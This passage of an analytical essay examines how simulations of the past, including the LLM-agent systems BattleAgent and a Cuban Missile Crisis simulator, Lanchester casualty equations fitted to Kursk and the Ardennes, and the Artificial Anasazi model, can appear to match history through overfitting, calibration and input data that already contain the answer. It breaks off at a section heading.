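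The comparison isn't entirely fair to BattleAgent, because the rule depends on which side won and the agents aren't told the winner. The English profile for Crécy comes close to revealing it, though. A rule that doesn't use the winner could assume that all armies lose the same share of their men. It would correctly predict that the French lose more men than the English in all three of their battles, because the French armies were larger. The preprint counts higher French losses as agreement with the record each time.

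### The verdict on the simulation

In the preprint, Lin and colleagues call the results of GPT-4 and GPT-4-vision "relatively reasonable" for Agincourt, Poitiers and Falkirk, though they acknowledge that the English losses at Agincourt and Poitiers are too high. The phrase is not very informative, because it covers both an almost 50-fold error at Poitiers and a near-perfect match at Falkirk. It fits the results for the losing armies but not for the English armies at Agincourt and Poitiers, whose light losses are among the best-known facts about those battles.

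In the conference paper, Lin and colleagues drop these battle-by-battle verdicts and discuss the limits more openly. They acknowledge that their measurements cover mainly the final loss figures, that people judged movement and decisions by looking at diagrams, and that the simulation lacks the specialist knowledge to estimate casualties. They still recommend it for teaching, which demands less accuracy than research. A class could learn from it how ground and distance limit a commander, but would get a wrong idea of how medieval armies lost men.

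An obvious next step would be to instruct the observer to give the winners fewer losses. Historians have already argued about such adjustments in other kinds of battle simulation. Karwansaray Publishers' *The value of simulating ancient battles* argues that it is circular to adjust a simulation's rules until the outcome resembles the ancient source and then use that outcome as evidence about the battle. The article's main example is *Lost Battles* (2009), in which the military historian Philip Sabin presents one set of rules for refighting many ancient battles.

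Sabin replied that the same model covers about three dozen battles, so a reconstruction that doesn't fit the others stands out. He added that players' choices raise questions that a static map leaves hidden, though he claims only "marginal extra insights" from this. His first point is sound and applies to BattleAgent. Lin and colleagues don't report adjusting the observer to the record, and they used one system for all four battles, so the English losses at Falkirk stand out as a coincidence, whereas a simulation of Falkirk alone would have looked like a success.

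Adjusting the observer would be legitimate calibration if Lin and colleagues then tested it on held-out battles, including an English defeat. The English won all four battles in the paper, so a system that always favoured the army with longbows would get every winner right. Stirling Bridge, where the Scots beat an English army ten months before Falkirk, would be a better test.

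## Kursk and the Ardennes: several equations that fit the same losses

Lin and colleagues had one uncertain loss figure for each medieval army. For the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, historians have daily figures for both sides' strength and losses, which military analysts have used to test equations for calculating casualties. These records contain errors but are much more reliable than the death tolls for Iraq or Crécy. The equations involve no language model that could have learned the outcome in training, so they show what can go wrong when researchers fit a model to past losses, even without outcome leakage.

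### Lanchester's equations

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations to show why concentrating forces pays on a modern battlefield. Many military simulations still calculate losses with equations of this kind. Their general form is

Blue's losses per day = a × Rᵖ × B^q

Red's losses per day = b × Bᵖ × R^q

where R and B are the strengths of the two sides, and a and b measure how effective each side's enemy is. The exponent p sets how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's strength, and q how strongly they depend on its own. Three combinations have names:

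- In the square law, p = 1 and q = 0. Losses depend only on the number of enemies, as when every enemy soldier aims at a visible target.
- In the linear law, p = 1 and q = 1. Losses also grow with a side's own numbers, as when the enemy fires into an area and hits more people if more are there.
- In the logarithmic law, p = 0 and q = 1. Losses depend only on a side's own numbers, as with disease or desertion. Later analysts added this law.

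Suppose Red has 1,000 soldiers, Blue has 500, and Blue loses 50 in a day. The square law gives this loss with a = 0.05 (0.05 × 1,000 = 50), the linear law with a = 0.0001 (0.0001 × 1,000 × 500 = 50), and the logarithmic law with a = 0.1 (0.1 × 500 = 50). The table shows Blue's losses under each law when the strengths change and these values of a stay the same.

| Red | Blue | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
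|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 | 250 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

All the laws predict the same losses on the first day. On a day when Blue has only 250 soldiers, the square law predicts 50 losses and the linear law predicts 25. But if both armies halve together, the square and logarithmic laws again predict the same losses. In general, if Red always has k times as many soldiers as Blue, then Rᵖ × B^q equals kᵖ × B^(p+q), so we can work out p + q from the losses, but not p and q separately.

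Real armies often grow and shrink together, because commanders send reinforcements to match the enemy's. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report a correlation of 0.6 between the two sides' strengths at Kursk. They also point out that a battle's starting and ending strengths alone support the square and linear laws equally.

### Fitting the equations to daily losses

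Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, used a database of the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg from 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. Bracken combined each side's forces into one number by counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40, then fitted the equations to the ten days of heaviest fighting out of the 33. A computer tried every combination of listed values for a, b, p and q and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between calculated and recorded losses.

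Bracken fitted four versions, which differed in whether they included support troops and whether they allowed for an attacker's advantage. The best exponents (p, q) were (1.0, 1.0), (0.8, 1.2), (1.3, 0.7) and (1.2, 0.8). Bracken concluded that the linear law fitted best.

The same search produced a different result for Kursk, where the German army attacked a bulge in the Soviet front in July 1943. The data cover the southern part of the battle from 4 to 18 July. In *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, Dinges (2001) left out the quiet first day and applied Bracken's method to the other 14. The best exponents were (0.1, 2.0), which is close to the logarithmic law, except that losses grow with the square of a side's own strength.

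The two exponents add up to 2 in all four of Bracken's versions and to 2.1 in Dinges's, probably because of the list of values permitted for a and b. Dinges's search allowed only values from 0.000000004 to 0.000000012. With numbers this small, Rᵖ × B^q must be around a trillion to give 10,000 losses a day, and since each army's strength was a few hundred thousand, p and q must add up to slightly more than 2. Under the square law, the largest permitted value would give less than one-hundredth of a casualty a day. The search therefore excluded both the square law and the logarithmic law from the start. Dinges describes this list as more comprehensive than Bracken's, so Bracken's search probably had the same limitation.

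Analysts disagree about which law fits the Ardennes losses. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Stymfal (2022) reports in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* that Fricker's best equation had p = 0 and q = 3. Pincombe and colleagues cite another study of the campaign that favoured a mixture of the logarithmic and linear laws.

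### Different exponents, similar scores

Later studies scored their fits with R², which compares an equation's errors with those of a rule that gives each side's average loss every day:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, 0 means a fit no better than the average, and a negative value means a worse one. The table gives Dinges's scores for Kursk, using Bracken's weights and three ways of counting strength: all combat units, only those in contact with the enemy, and only those fighting. The last row gives the best exponents Dinges found in a wider search.

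| Equation | All units | Units in contact | Units fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Linear law | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic law | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Best exponents | 0.24 (5.70, 1.25) | 0.06 (−0.35, 1.00) | 0.58 (0.40, 1.40) |

When Dinges counted only fighting units, the logarithmic law, which ignores the enemy's strength, fitted almost as well as the linear law, in which losses are proportional to it. This is equifinality, since two incompatible explanations fit the same losses about equally well. With all units counted, another fitting method gave exponents of 5.75 and 3.34 and an R² of 0.11, slightly worse than the linear law's 0.13.

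The best exponents also differ greatly between the two battles. Dinges's wider search gave p = 1.4 and q = −2.6 for ten days of the Ardennes, with an R² of 0.57. Doubling the enemy's strength multiplies a side's losses by 2.6 under these exponents and by 52 under the Kursk exponents for all units. Doubling a side's own strength cuts its losses to a sixth in the Ardennes equation and more than doubles them in the Kursk one. Dinges reports that Turker Turkes, in an earlier thesis, tested the Kursk data against the values that Bracken and Fricker had fitted to the Ardennes and found that they did not fit.

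In the most thorough comparison, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Lucas and Turkes examined how well many combinations of parameter values explained both battles. A variety of equations fitted about equally well, so small differences in method could change the best fit considerably, which explains why earlier studies of the Ardennes had disagreed. None of the three laws fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. Pincombe and colleagues give the laws' R² values as about 0.3 for the Ardennes and 0.1 for Kursk, with little difference between the laws. In *Category Lanchester Equations*, the Dupuy Institute sums up the tests on both battles as "they failed". The Institute is an American research organisation that helped to build the Kursk database.

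From 5 to 18 July, German manpower at Kursk stayed between about 294,000 and 307,000, while daily German losses ranged from 949 to 6,192. Soviet manpower fell by 19% and daily German losses by 83%. Explaining this drop by Soviet numbers alone would require a p of about 8.6. On 12 July, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, the Soviets lost 19,422 men, two and a half times as many as the day before, though neither army's size had changed much. Losses depended mainly on how hard the armies fought each day, and the equations leave that out.

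This is probably also why the fits improve when Dinges counts only the units that were fighting. The Soviets had about 253,000 men in fighting units on 12 July and 38,000 on 17 July, so this count partly measures how much fighting took place. An analyst can look up the count in the records afterwards, but a planner would have to forecast it.

A simple rule does about as well as the equations based on total strength. Predicting that each side will lose as many soldiers as it lost the day before gives an R² of about 0.05 from 6 July onwards. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) divides the battle into four phases, such as the German attack on prepared defences and the German withdrawal. According to Pincombe and colleagues, fitting each phase separately raised the R² of all three laws to about 0.8, but using the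 average loss in each phase, with no equation, also gave 0.8. The size of the armies therefore adds almost nothing once the phase is known.

Pincombe and colleagues examined the mechanism behind the linear law, which assumes that more soldiers fire more shots into the area the enemy occupies. Soviet losses had a correlation of 0.89 with the daily tonnage of German small-arms ammunition multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, as the law would suggest. But the tonnage was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so the number of soldiers was a poor guide to the number of shots. Researchers learn more about the cause by measuring an intermediate step like this than by fitting another equation to the same losses.

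### An excellent fit without the enemy

The same equations fit the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima far better. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the number of American troops still in action each day, and analysts have often cited the result as proof of the law. Stymfal repeated the calculation and tried other exponents. Engel's fit has an R² of 0.994. Stymfal's best fits have an R² of 0.994 for the square law, 0.903 for the linear law and 0.941 for the logarithmic law, and a wide range of other exponents gives values above 0.99.

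These scores are high partly because they measure troops remaining instead of daily losses. The number remaining changes gradually as losses add up, so an equation with roughly the right total loss will follow it closely even if it is wrong about most individual days. When Stymfal calculated the coefficient a separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although Lanchester's theory assumes it is constant.

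The logarithmic law matches the American figures with an R² of 0.94, but its account of Japanese losses is absurd. Historians have no daily figures for the Japanese garrison and know only that it started at 21,500 men and ended at about zero. Under this law American losses don't depend on Japanese strength, so the value of b doesn't affect how well the equation matches the American figures. Stymfal's value of 0.516 means that the garrison loses about half its remaining men every day. It would have fewer than 600 after five days, in a battle that lasted five weeks.

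### Overfitting

Adding adjustable values can make a model fit old data better but new data worse. This is called overfitting, and it happens when the model reproduces accidents of the data it was built on as well as the underlying pattern. Dinges, for example, had a program search for the weights that gave the best fit, instead of accepting Bracken's judgement that a tank is worth 20 soldiers. For all units at Kursk, this raised R² from 0.11 to 0.32.

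The resulting weights make a tank worth one soldier and an artillery piece worth 615, even though the battle is famous for its tanks. An armoured personnel carrier is worth 121 soldiers here, but one soldier when only fighting units are counted and 197 in the Ardennes. When Dinges allowed negative weights, all three kinds of weapon received them, which would mean that extra tanks made an army weaker. The fitted exponents are also implausible. Both are about 6.8, so the equation predicts 3.7 times the losses if both armies are 10% larger. It has the highest R² of any equation that Dinges fitted to all units, but it is not a credible guide to another battle.

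This version has seven adjustable values (three weights, two exponents, a and b), and the data consist of 14 days of losses for two armies, or 28 figures. That would be thin even if the days were independent, and they are not. The same commanders fought over the same ground, each day's strength was the previous day's minus losses and plus reinforcements, and heavy fighting on one day usually continued on the next. The correlation between German losses on one day and the next is about 0.57. For a series with a day-to-day correlation of r, a standard correction gives the number of independent days that would fix the average equally well:

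14 × (1 − r) / (1 + r) = 14 × 0.43 / 1.57 ≈ 4

Fourteen days of German losses therefore provide about as much information as four independent observations, which happens to be the number of phases. Holding back the last few days of Kursk as a test would not help, because those days share most of the circumstances of the days used for fitting. To test whether an equation describes battles in general, researchers need to hold back whole battles.

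### The Dupuy Institute's test on other battles

The Dupuy Institute ran such a test in 1996, which Christopher Lawrence describes in articles collected in *Category TNDM*. The Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM), a combat model by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, multiplies a basic loss rate and the number of soldiers by factors for terrain, weather, surprise, the ratio of forces and other conditions. Dupuy's earlier version had been checked against 149 engagements, most of which lasted one to three days. The new test used 76 battalion-level engagements, dating from the First World War to the decades after 1945, and only three of them came from the earlier set.

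The first results were poor. The table gives average losses as a percentage of each force.

| Side | Calculated by the model | Recorded | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 5.75 | 9.50 | 10.73 |
| Defender | 17.93 | 26.59 | 27.49 |

The model predicted only about 60% of attackers' losses and two-thirds of defenders', a shortfall too large to be due to chance. For both sides, the typical error was larger than the average loss. The test was also not entirely clean, because a colleague had multiplied all the First World War loss rates by four before the runs, knowing from experience that the model needed this adjustment.

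The test showed where the model failed. The TNDM reduces losses in proportion to time, so a two-hour fight gets a twelfth of a day's losses. Many of the new engagements were short, and the model underestimated their losses. Lawrence tried a square-root formula, which didn't help, and then settled on treating every fight of under four hours as if it had lasted four. The model also underestimated losses when one side attacked or defended at almost any cost. At Tu-Vu, where the Viet Minh attacked a French colonial garrison, the model gave 208 casualties for the attackers and 140 for the defenders, but the real figures were 1,200 and 250. From seven engagements with Japanese forces, Lawrence derived a factor of 2.5 to apply to both sides' losses in such battles.

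With these corrections, the model came within 5 percentage points of attackers' losses in 70% of First World War engagements, almost 75% of Second World War ones and 60% of later ones. The model fitted defenders' losses less well, so Lawrence used a margin of 10 points for them, and its predictions fell within that margin in 70%, almost 75% and about 55% of engagements in the same three periods. A wider margin is reasonable for larger losses, but Lawrence chose it after seeing the errors. Sargent advises setting margins in advance to prevent this.

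Lawrence had used the same 76 engagements to find the corrections, so these improved scores no longer come from held-out battles. However, Lawrence expected the factor of 2.5 from the Japanese battles to be too high for later wars, and was surprised that it suited the 15 engagements of this kind after 1945. This result is close to a test on new data, though Lawrence had already noticed the pattern in the data before running the model. Lawrence recognised that the corrections needed a further test and planned to run the revised model on a second set of engagements.

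Adjusting a model after a test can defeat the purpose of held-out data. In a separate test of whether it picked the right winner, the model failed to give the British a win at Goose Green, Two Sisters, Mount Longdon or Tumbledown, four Falklands War battles that they won. The Institute then gave the British multipliers of 2.4, 1.7, 2.3 and 1.9 for the quality of their troops, and the model had them winning all four. British troops were probably better than their opponents, as Lawrence argues, but a value that changes from battle to battle within one short war can't predict the next battle. Such tests are still rare. In *Category Combat Databases*, the Institute notes that modellers often verify combat models but much less often validate them.

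### What carries over to LLM agents

Researchers adjust an LLM agent mainly through its prompt, which is much easier to overfit than an equation. Dinges's most flexible equation had seven adjustable values, which a reader can compare with the 28 figures. A prompt has no such count, because any word may matter, and researchers seldom report how many wordings they tried. The simulation of the Cuban Missile Crisis is an example of prompt adjustment.

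Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on four battles, and each prompt does no better than guess the winner. The chance that a given prompt gets all four right is 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or 72%. A prompt that gets all four right will look like a discovery, but it will have only a 50% chance of picking the winner of a fifth battle. Researchers should report how many prompts they tried and how the first one scored. The Dupuy Institute reported its first results even though they were unflattering.

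The flat range of good fits also carries over to language-model simulations. If a prompt describing a commander as cautious and one describing the same commander as bold but short of supplies give the same losses, a researcher can't tell from the losses which description is right. Dinges could map the R² for every pair of exponents and see how little it varied. Nobody can map every possible prompt, but a researcher can write several based on different historical explanations and check whether any of them fits the record better than the others.

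A fair test of an adjusted BattleAgent would require holding back whole battles, which is harder with LLM agents than with equations. An equation fitted to the Ardennes contains nothing about Kursk, so Kursk can test it, but an LLM's training data probably includes accounts of both battles. Small engagements like those in the Dupuy Institute's set would make better tests than Kursk, because people have written far less about them.

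## Long House Valley: a population curve that came from the input data

A model can match the past because its input data already contain most of the answer. A well-studied example is Artificial Anasazi, an agent-based model of Long House Valley, a farming valley in north-eastern Arizona, from AD 800 to 1350. Its agents follow hand-written rules and use no language model. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) report in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* that the model closely reproduces the rise and fall of the valley's population.

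The valley covers 96 square kilometres. Its farmers, whom archaeologists have called the Anasazi, were ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples. They left around 1300, when people abandoned the whole region, and archaeologists still disagree about why.

### How the simulated households live

Each agent is a household of five that needs 800 kg of maize a year, or 160 kg per person. The household farms one plot and can store up to two years' supply.

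Every April, the program adds the household's stored grain to the harvest the household expects, which is the same as last year's. If the total won't last the coming year, the household moves its farm to the nearest free plot that should yield at least 800 kg and settles within a kilometre of it, on poorer land and as close to water as possible. If no plot in the valley is good enough, the household leaves permanently.

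Each year from the age of 16, a household has about a one-in-eight chance of producing a new household, which takes a third of the stored grain. In the model's default version, households die at 30, so each has 14 fertile years and produces an average of up to 14 × 0.125, or 1.75, new ones. At that rate, the population could double in about 29 years and fill the available land fairly quickly. After that, the harvest limits the number of households.

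### From tree rings to maize

Tree rings supply a drought index for each year, and crop statistics from south-western Colorado turn the index into kilograms of maize per hectare. Sediments and pollen show slower changes, such as the rise and fall of groundwater.

Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and examined why it fitted. In the rebuilt version, the basic yield of a hectare is

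yield = y × q × H

where y depends on the year's drought index and the part of the valley, q is the soil quality of that hectare, and H is a multiplier for the whole valley. A second setting, the harvest variance, determines how much harvests differ around the average.

These two settings largely determine how many households the valley can feed. The table applies them to the yields that *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* gives for the northern and middle valley. It shows the share of hectares that would produce at least 800 kg if soil quality follows a bell curve centered on 1, with the harvest variance as its standard deviation.

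| Drought index | Yield before adjustment (kg) | H = 1, variance 0.1 (default) | H = 0.6, variance 0.4 (calibrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or lower (very dry) | 617 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| −3 to −1 | 719 | 13% | 1.6% |
| −1 to 1 | 821 | 60% | 6% |
| 1 to 3 | 988 | 97% | 19% |
| 3 or higher (very wet) | 1,153 | 99.9% | 35% |

The calibrated settings make the valley much poorer in normal years but leave a few excellent plots where some households can survive a moderate drought.

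### How archaeologists estimated the population

Nobody recorded how many people lived in the valley, so archaeologists surveyed all of it for sites where people had lived and estimated the population from the ruins. Axtell and colleagues count one pithouse (a house dug partly into the ground) or five surface rooms as one household. *Life with the artificial Anasazi* (Diamond, 2002) shows the results as numbers of people, assuming five per house.

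In *Simulating Prehistoric Population Dynamics and Adaptive Behavioral Responses to the Environment*, Warren (2018) reviews the weaknesses of such estimates. The estimates depend on the assumptions that people used similar buildings in the same way, that archaeologists can tell when each building was occupied, and that a household always needed the same space. One study of serving vessels suggests that families in the region grew larger over time. A household of seven would need 1,120 kg of maize instead of 800, so the same harvest would feed 29% fewer households.

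Dating errors can matter more. Suppose pottery dates ten houses to between 1050 and 1100, but each house was occupied for only 15 years. On average, three were occupied at once, so a researcher who counts all ten as occupied throughout gets more than three times the true number. In many places archaeologists can check such estimates against skeletons, but the survey of Long House Valley found no burials.

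Comparing the curve with the model can't reveal an error that scales the whole curve by the same factor. If the archaeologists counted twice as many households as there were, a modeller could still match their curve by raising H until the valley fed twice as many. The match can support the timing of the rises and falls, but not the number of people.

### Calibrating the model

An earlier version with the default settings reproduced the general pattern but had far too many households. When the modellers changed the agents' settings to reduce the number of households, the population collapsed too early. Lowering the harvest alone would not have helped either. With H at 0.6 and the variance still at 0.1, a hectare would have to be more than six standard deviations better than average to feed a household in a normal year, so practically no land would qualify.

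Axtell and colleagues therefore adjusted eight settings. Six were the lowest and highest values for the age at which households die, the age at which they stop producing new households, and the yearly chance of producing one. The other two were the average harvest and its variance. For each combination they compared the simulated number of households, S, with the archaeological estimate, A, in every year t, and combined the differences in three ways:

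- L1 = Σ |Sₜ − Aₜ|, the sum of all the yearly errors
- L2 = √Σ (Sₜ − Aₜ)², which gives large errors more weight
- L∞ = the largest error in any single year

An error of 10 households in each of three years gives an L1 of 30, an L2 of about 17 and an L∞ of 10. If a model is exactly right in two years and wrong by 30 households in the third, all three measures are 30. Axtell and colleagues looked for both the best single run and the best average of 15 runs.

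The table compares their results with two later calibrations, one by Janssen and one by Stonedahl. Stonedahl used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, started from Stonedahl's settings.

| Calibration | Age at death | End of fertility | Yearly chance of a new household | Harvest multiplier | Harvest variance |
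|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axtell and colleagues, best run, L1 | 26–32 | 30–32 | 0.125–0.129 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Axtell and colleagues, best run, L2 | 30–39 | 28–30 | 0.120–0.125 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Axtell and colleagues, 15 runs, L2 | 25–38 | 30–38 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Janssen, 15 runs, L1 and L2 | 38 | 34 | 0.155 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Stonedahl | 40–50 | 29–34 | 0.17–0.20 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

The harvest settings agree closely, but the settings for household lifespan and splitting do not. The highest harvest multiplier, Stonedahl's 0.64, is paired with a need of 185 kg of maize per person instead of the usual 160. At 160 kg, it would be equivalent to about 0.55, almost the same as Janssen's. The population curve therefore constrains how much food the valley produces but hardly constrains how long households last or how often they split.

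The calibrated harvest may also be unrealistically low. Axtell and colleagues state that households used only 64% of the potential maize, allowing for fallow land, pests, mildew and seed. This is close to the calibrated multiplier of 0.6, but they don't say whether their yields already include this reduction. If the yields do include it, the model matches the population only when households get 38% of the potential harvest (0.64 × 0.6).

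Axtell and colleagues conclude that differences between agents are crucial to the model's accuracy, but their settings give little support for this. Every household has the same chance of splitting in the settings that gave the best averages of 15 runs, and the chance varies very little in those that gave the best single runs. The largest change from the earlier version was in the harvest, whose variance rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Because they changed the households and the land together, the better fit doesn't show that differences between households mattered.

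### What the model got right and wrong

The best run follows the population curve closely, although it has too few households in the first 200 years and too many just after 1100. The model also reproduces the clustering of settlements along the boundaries between the valley's zones and the population's gradual move north. How well it predicts the exact locations of settlements varies from year to year.

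The model's clearest failure is that its valley still has farmers after 1300, mostly in small settlements in the north, when the real valley had been abandoned. Axtell and colleagues infer that the drought can't fully explain why people left. They suggest that social ties led the remaining people to leave with the others, that disease struck a hungry population, or that too few people remained to keep up their institutions.

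This result is useful because the scored period ran until 1350, which included decades when the real valley was empty. Settings that emptied the simulated valley by 1300 would have scored better in those decades, but the search evidently found none that also matched the earlier centuries. The inference still depends on the reconstructed yields. It also doesn't favour any of the proposed explanations, since a modeller could add a rule for disease or for following departing neighbours, and either rule could empty the valley on time.

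### Taking the households out

Janssen tested how much the agents contribute by comparing the model with a much simpler calculation of the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households its land can feed in a given year. The calculation counts the hectares that each yield enough to feed one household and uses that number as the population. It doesn't simulate people moving, having children or dying.

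The full model's success depends on the two harvest settings, and Janssen found that the households' behaviour improves the fit only modestly over carrying capacity alone. The best settings are also nearly the same with and without households. When fit is measured by L2, the best multiplier is 0.56 and the best variance is 0.40 in both versions. When fit is measured by L1, the best multiplier is 0.54 without households and 0.56 with them.

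The households' rate of growth may explain why they add so little. When the harvest improves, the households take a few decades to fill the new land, and when it worsens, those without enough food have to leave. Their number therefore follows the carrying capacity with a delay, which may account for part of the modest improvement.

Axtell and colleagues describe their model as a "strictly environmental account" of the valley's history, and Janssen's result supports that part of their claim. It weakens their further claim that specifying agents who generate a history goes a long way towards explaining it, because most of the history can be reproduced without the agents. Archaeologists already knew about the connection with climate. Warren cites work from 1985 and earlier that found population in the area followed long-term changes in moisture.

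The test shows only that the real farmers' decisions had little visible effect on the number of households, not that those decisions were unimportant. It also doesn't cover where people lived, which the full model simulates too. Both versions were fitted to the same curve, so neither has been tested on data held back from the fitting.

### Changing how households choose their land

Gunaratne and Garibay replaced only the rule that households use to choose their next plot, which originally picked the nearest one. They supplied nine possible factors, such as soil quality, distance and the presence of neighbours, and let a program combine them into new rules. They ran 20 searches, each with 100 generations of 50 rules, and kept the rule with the smallest error from each.

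The errors of these 20 rules range from 687 to 755, compared with 734 for the best earlier calibration of the original model. Gunaratne and Garibay call this figure the root mean square error, but it is probably the square root of the summed squared errors, the same as L2. It can't be an average in households, because the estimated population never exceeded 250. Over 550 years, it works out to a typical error of 29 to 32 households a year for the 20 rules and 31 for the original model.

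| Rule for choosing the next plot | Error in each search that found it |
|---|---|
| Nearest plot (original rule, earlier calibration) | 734 |
| Farthest plot | 728, 753 |
| Best soil | 706, 729 |
| Different zone of the valley | 715, 724, 730, 753 |
| Mixture of six considerations | 687 |

Households that move as far away as possible match the population curve about as well as households that move as little as possible. The differences between rules are also small compared with the variation due to chance. Four searches arrived at the same rule, moving to a different zone, yet their errors differ by up to 38, more than half the range across all 20 searches. Each error is the lowest from thousands of attempts, so luck makes all of them look better.

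Gunaratne and Garibay also ran the original nearest-plot rule and three new ones 100 times each, varying the settings by up to 5% around Stonedahl's values. The new rules favoured good soil, alone or together with neighbours or a different zone, and had significantly smaller errors. This is better evidence than the searches, and it shows that the nearest-plot rule is more sensitive to its settings. But they also claim that their results falsify the original rule as an account of how the ancestral Pueblo people chose land. One population curve can't show that, because opposite rules fit it equally well.

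They acknowledge that they didn't test the rules against the map of settlements. That would be a stronger test, because a rule that sends households to the far end of the valley should produce a different map from one that keeps them close to home, even if both produce the same total population.

In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, Grüne-Yanoff had already argued that matching the curve provides little support for the rules, because indefinitely many other rules would match it about as well. Other evidence for the rules is hard to find, because nobody can observe these farmers or run experiments on them. The modellers relied on studies of later Pueblo communities and other subsistence farmers, but small farming societies differ widely in how much they share and cooperate. The same rules also have to hold both when settlers are filling an empty valley and when most people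 are leaving it.

In one poor example, Grüne-Yanoff writes that Axtell and colleagues got similar results with individuals of different ages in place of households, but they only proposed to try this. Warren later did so, giving individuals realistic birth and death rates, and reports that added realism could produce populations that departed from the archaeological record. A search that selects rules for their fit can easily find different rules that match the curve, but a more realistic rule won't necessarily match it.

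### People from outside the valley

In the original model, the population can grow only through new households formed inside the valley. The real valley probably also received migrants from Black Mesa, the neighbouring upland, whose inhabitants left around 1150. The valley's population rose sharply after about 1180, and Warren attributes at least part of the rise to these migrants. A model that produces the same rise through births alone matches the number of households partly for the wrong reason.

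Warren compared droughts on Black Mesa with the valley's population and found that the population often grew after periods of stress. The pattern was weaker when Warren divided the climate record into fixed intervals of 8 or 25 years, so it depends partly on how one defines stress. Warren then built a model that covers both areas and lets people move between them. Its results support the view that changes in harvests drove migration.

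The successor models share most of their environmental data with the original. According to the Computational Model Library's *Artificial Long House Valley*, the version that simulates individuals estimates maize yields by the same method. So if the old and new models agree about when the valley was full, that is not independent confirmation.

Artificial Anasazi is still valuable because other researchers can examine and change its parts. Janssen (2013), in *Artificial Anasazi*, published a version of the rebuilt code that others can run and alter. While rebuilding the model, Janssen had already found differences between the published description and the original program. For example, households eat their grain month by month in the description, but the program works in whole years. Because the model keeps climate, land and decisions separate, researchers can replace one and keep the others.

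### The same test with LLM agents

A researcher can test a simulation with LLM agents in the same way, by changing only the agents' decisions and keeping the profiles, permitted actions, rules for consequences and measure of fit fixed.

The simplest replacement is a formula that calculates the outcome directly from the inputs, like Janssen's count of hectares. If the inputs are mostly prose, the researcher can instead give the LLM all the profiles at once and ask for the final result in a single answer. If that answer matches the record as well as the full simulation does, the rounds of interaction did not improve the match.

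Another version has agents pick at random from the permitted actions. In BattleAgent, random commanders would replace the LLM commanders while the GPT-4 observer still estimated the losses. If those losses still came close to the cited figures for Falkirk, the commanders' decisions would not explain the match. A subtler version records the LLM's actions and shuffles them between agents and rounds. The simulation then has as many envoys, alliances and declarations of war as before, but they no longer respond to events.

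Suppose an LLM simulation of a valley has a typical error of 31 households a year. A rule that always predicts the average population has an error of 58, and a carrying-capacity formula has an error of 35. The share of the improvement that the inputs provide without any agents is

(58 − 35) / (58 − 31) = 23 / 27 = 85%

If repeated runs show that the four-household difference is more than chance, the LLM agents account for the other 15%. The researcher should calibrate each version separately, as Janssen did, because settings chosen for the full simulation would disadvantage the simpler versions. The comparison should also use more than one measure, because agents can improve the match on one and worsen it on another, as the LLM decisions did in the stadium study.

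WarAgent's runs without an assassination are a partial example of the test. They removed the trigger but kept the profiles, and the agents still formed nearly the same alliances. Runs with random agents would show whether the LLM's decisions contributed to the alliances. If they did, a researcher would still need foils to tell reasoning from memory.

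## The Cuban Missile Crisis: a simulation steered towards the known ending

In Long House Valley, the climate and soil data already contained most of the population curve. In a simulation with LLM agents, the researchers' instructions can contain the answer, especially if the researchers revise those instructions after seeing how a run ended. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs social simulations automatically, and tests it mainly on the Cuban Missile Crisis. The preprint came out in December 2025 and a revised version in July 2026.

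The crisis lasted thirteen days in October 1962. After an American U-2 spy plane found Soviet missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy consulted a secret committee, chose a naval blockade over air strikes, and announced it on 22 October. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

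### From a request to a cast of agents

The system's stages are modelled on film-making. A "Screenwriter" agent running on GPT-4o turns a user's request into several draft scripts. Each script sets out a goal, the factors that may influence the outcome, the quantities to measure, the settings for each experiment and, in the revised version, a storyline. Four "Director" agents running on GPT-5-mini check the parts in order and send faulty ones back.

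A chief director then scores every script out of 100. Ethics is worth 50 points, all or nothing. The other 50 depend on scientific soundness, fit with the request, control over conditions, robustness and ease of running the experiment. The best of the four scripts for the missile crisis scored 83.5, so it passed the ethics check and earned 33.5 of the other 50 points, or 67%.

Finally, an "Actor Factory" creates the agents and gives them identities, knowledge, goals and relationships. The missile crisis simulation needed only two agents, one for the United States and one for the Soviet Union, and both ran on GPT-4o. The simulation moves forward one day at a time. The agents communicate through a shared channel, and the program calculates an index of international tension at the end of each day.

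### Where the known history comes in

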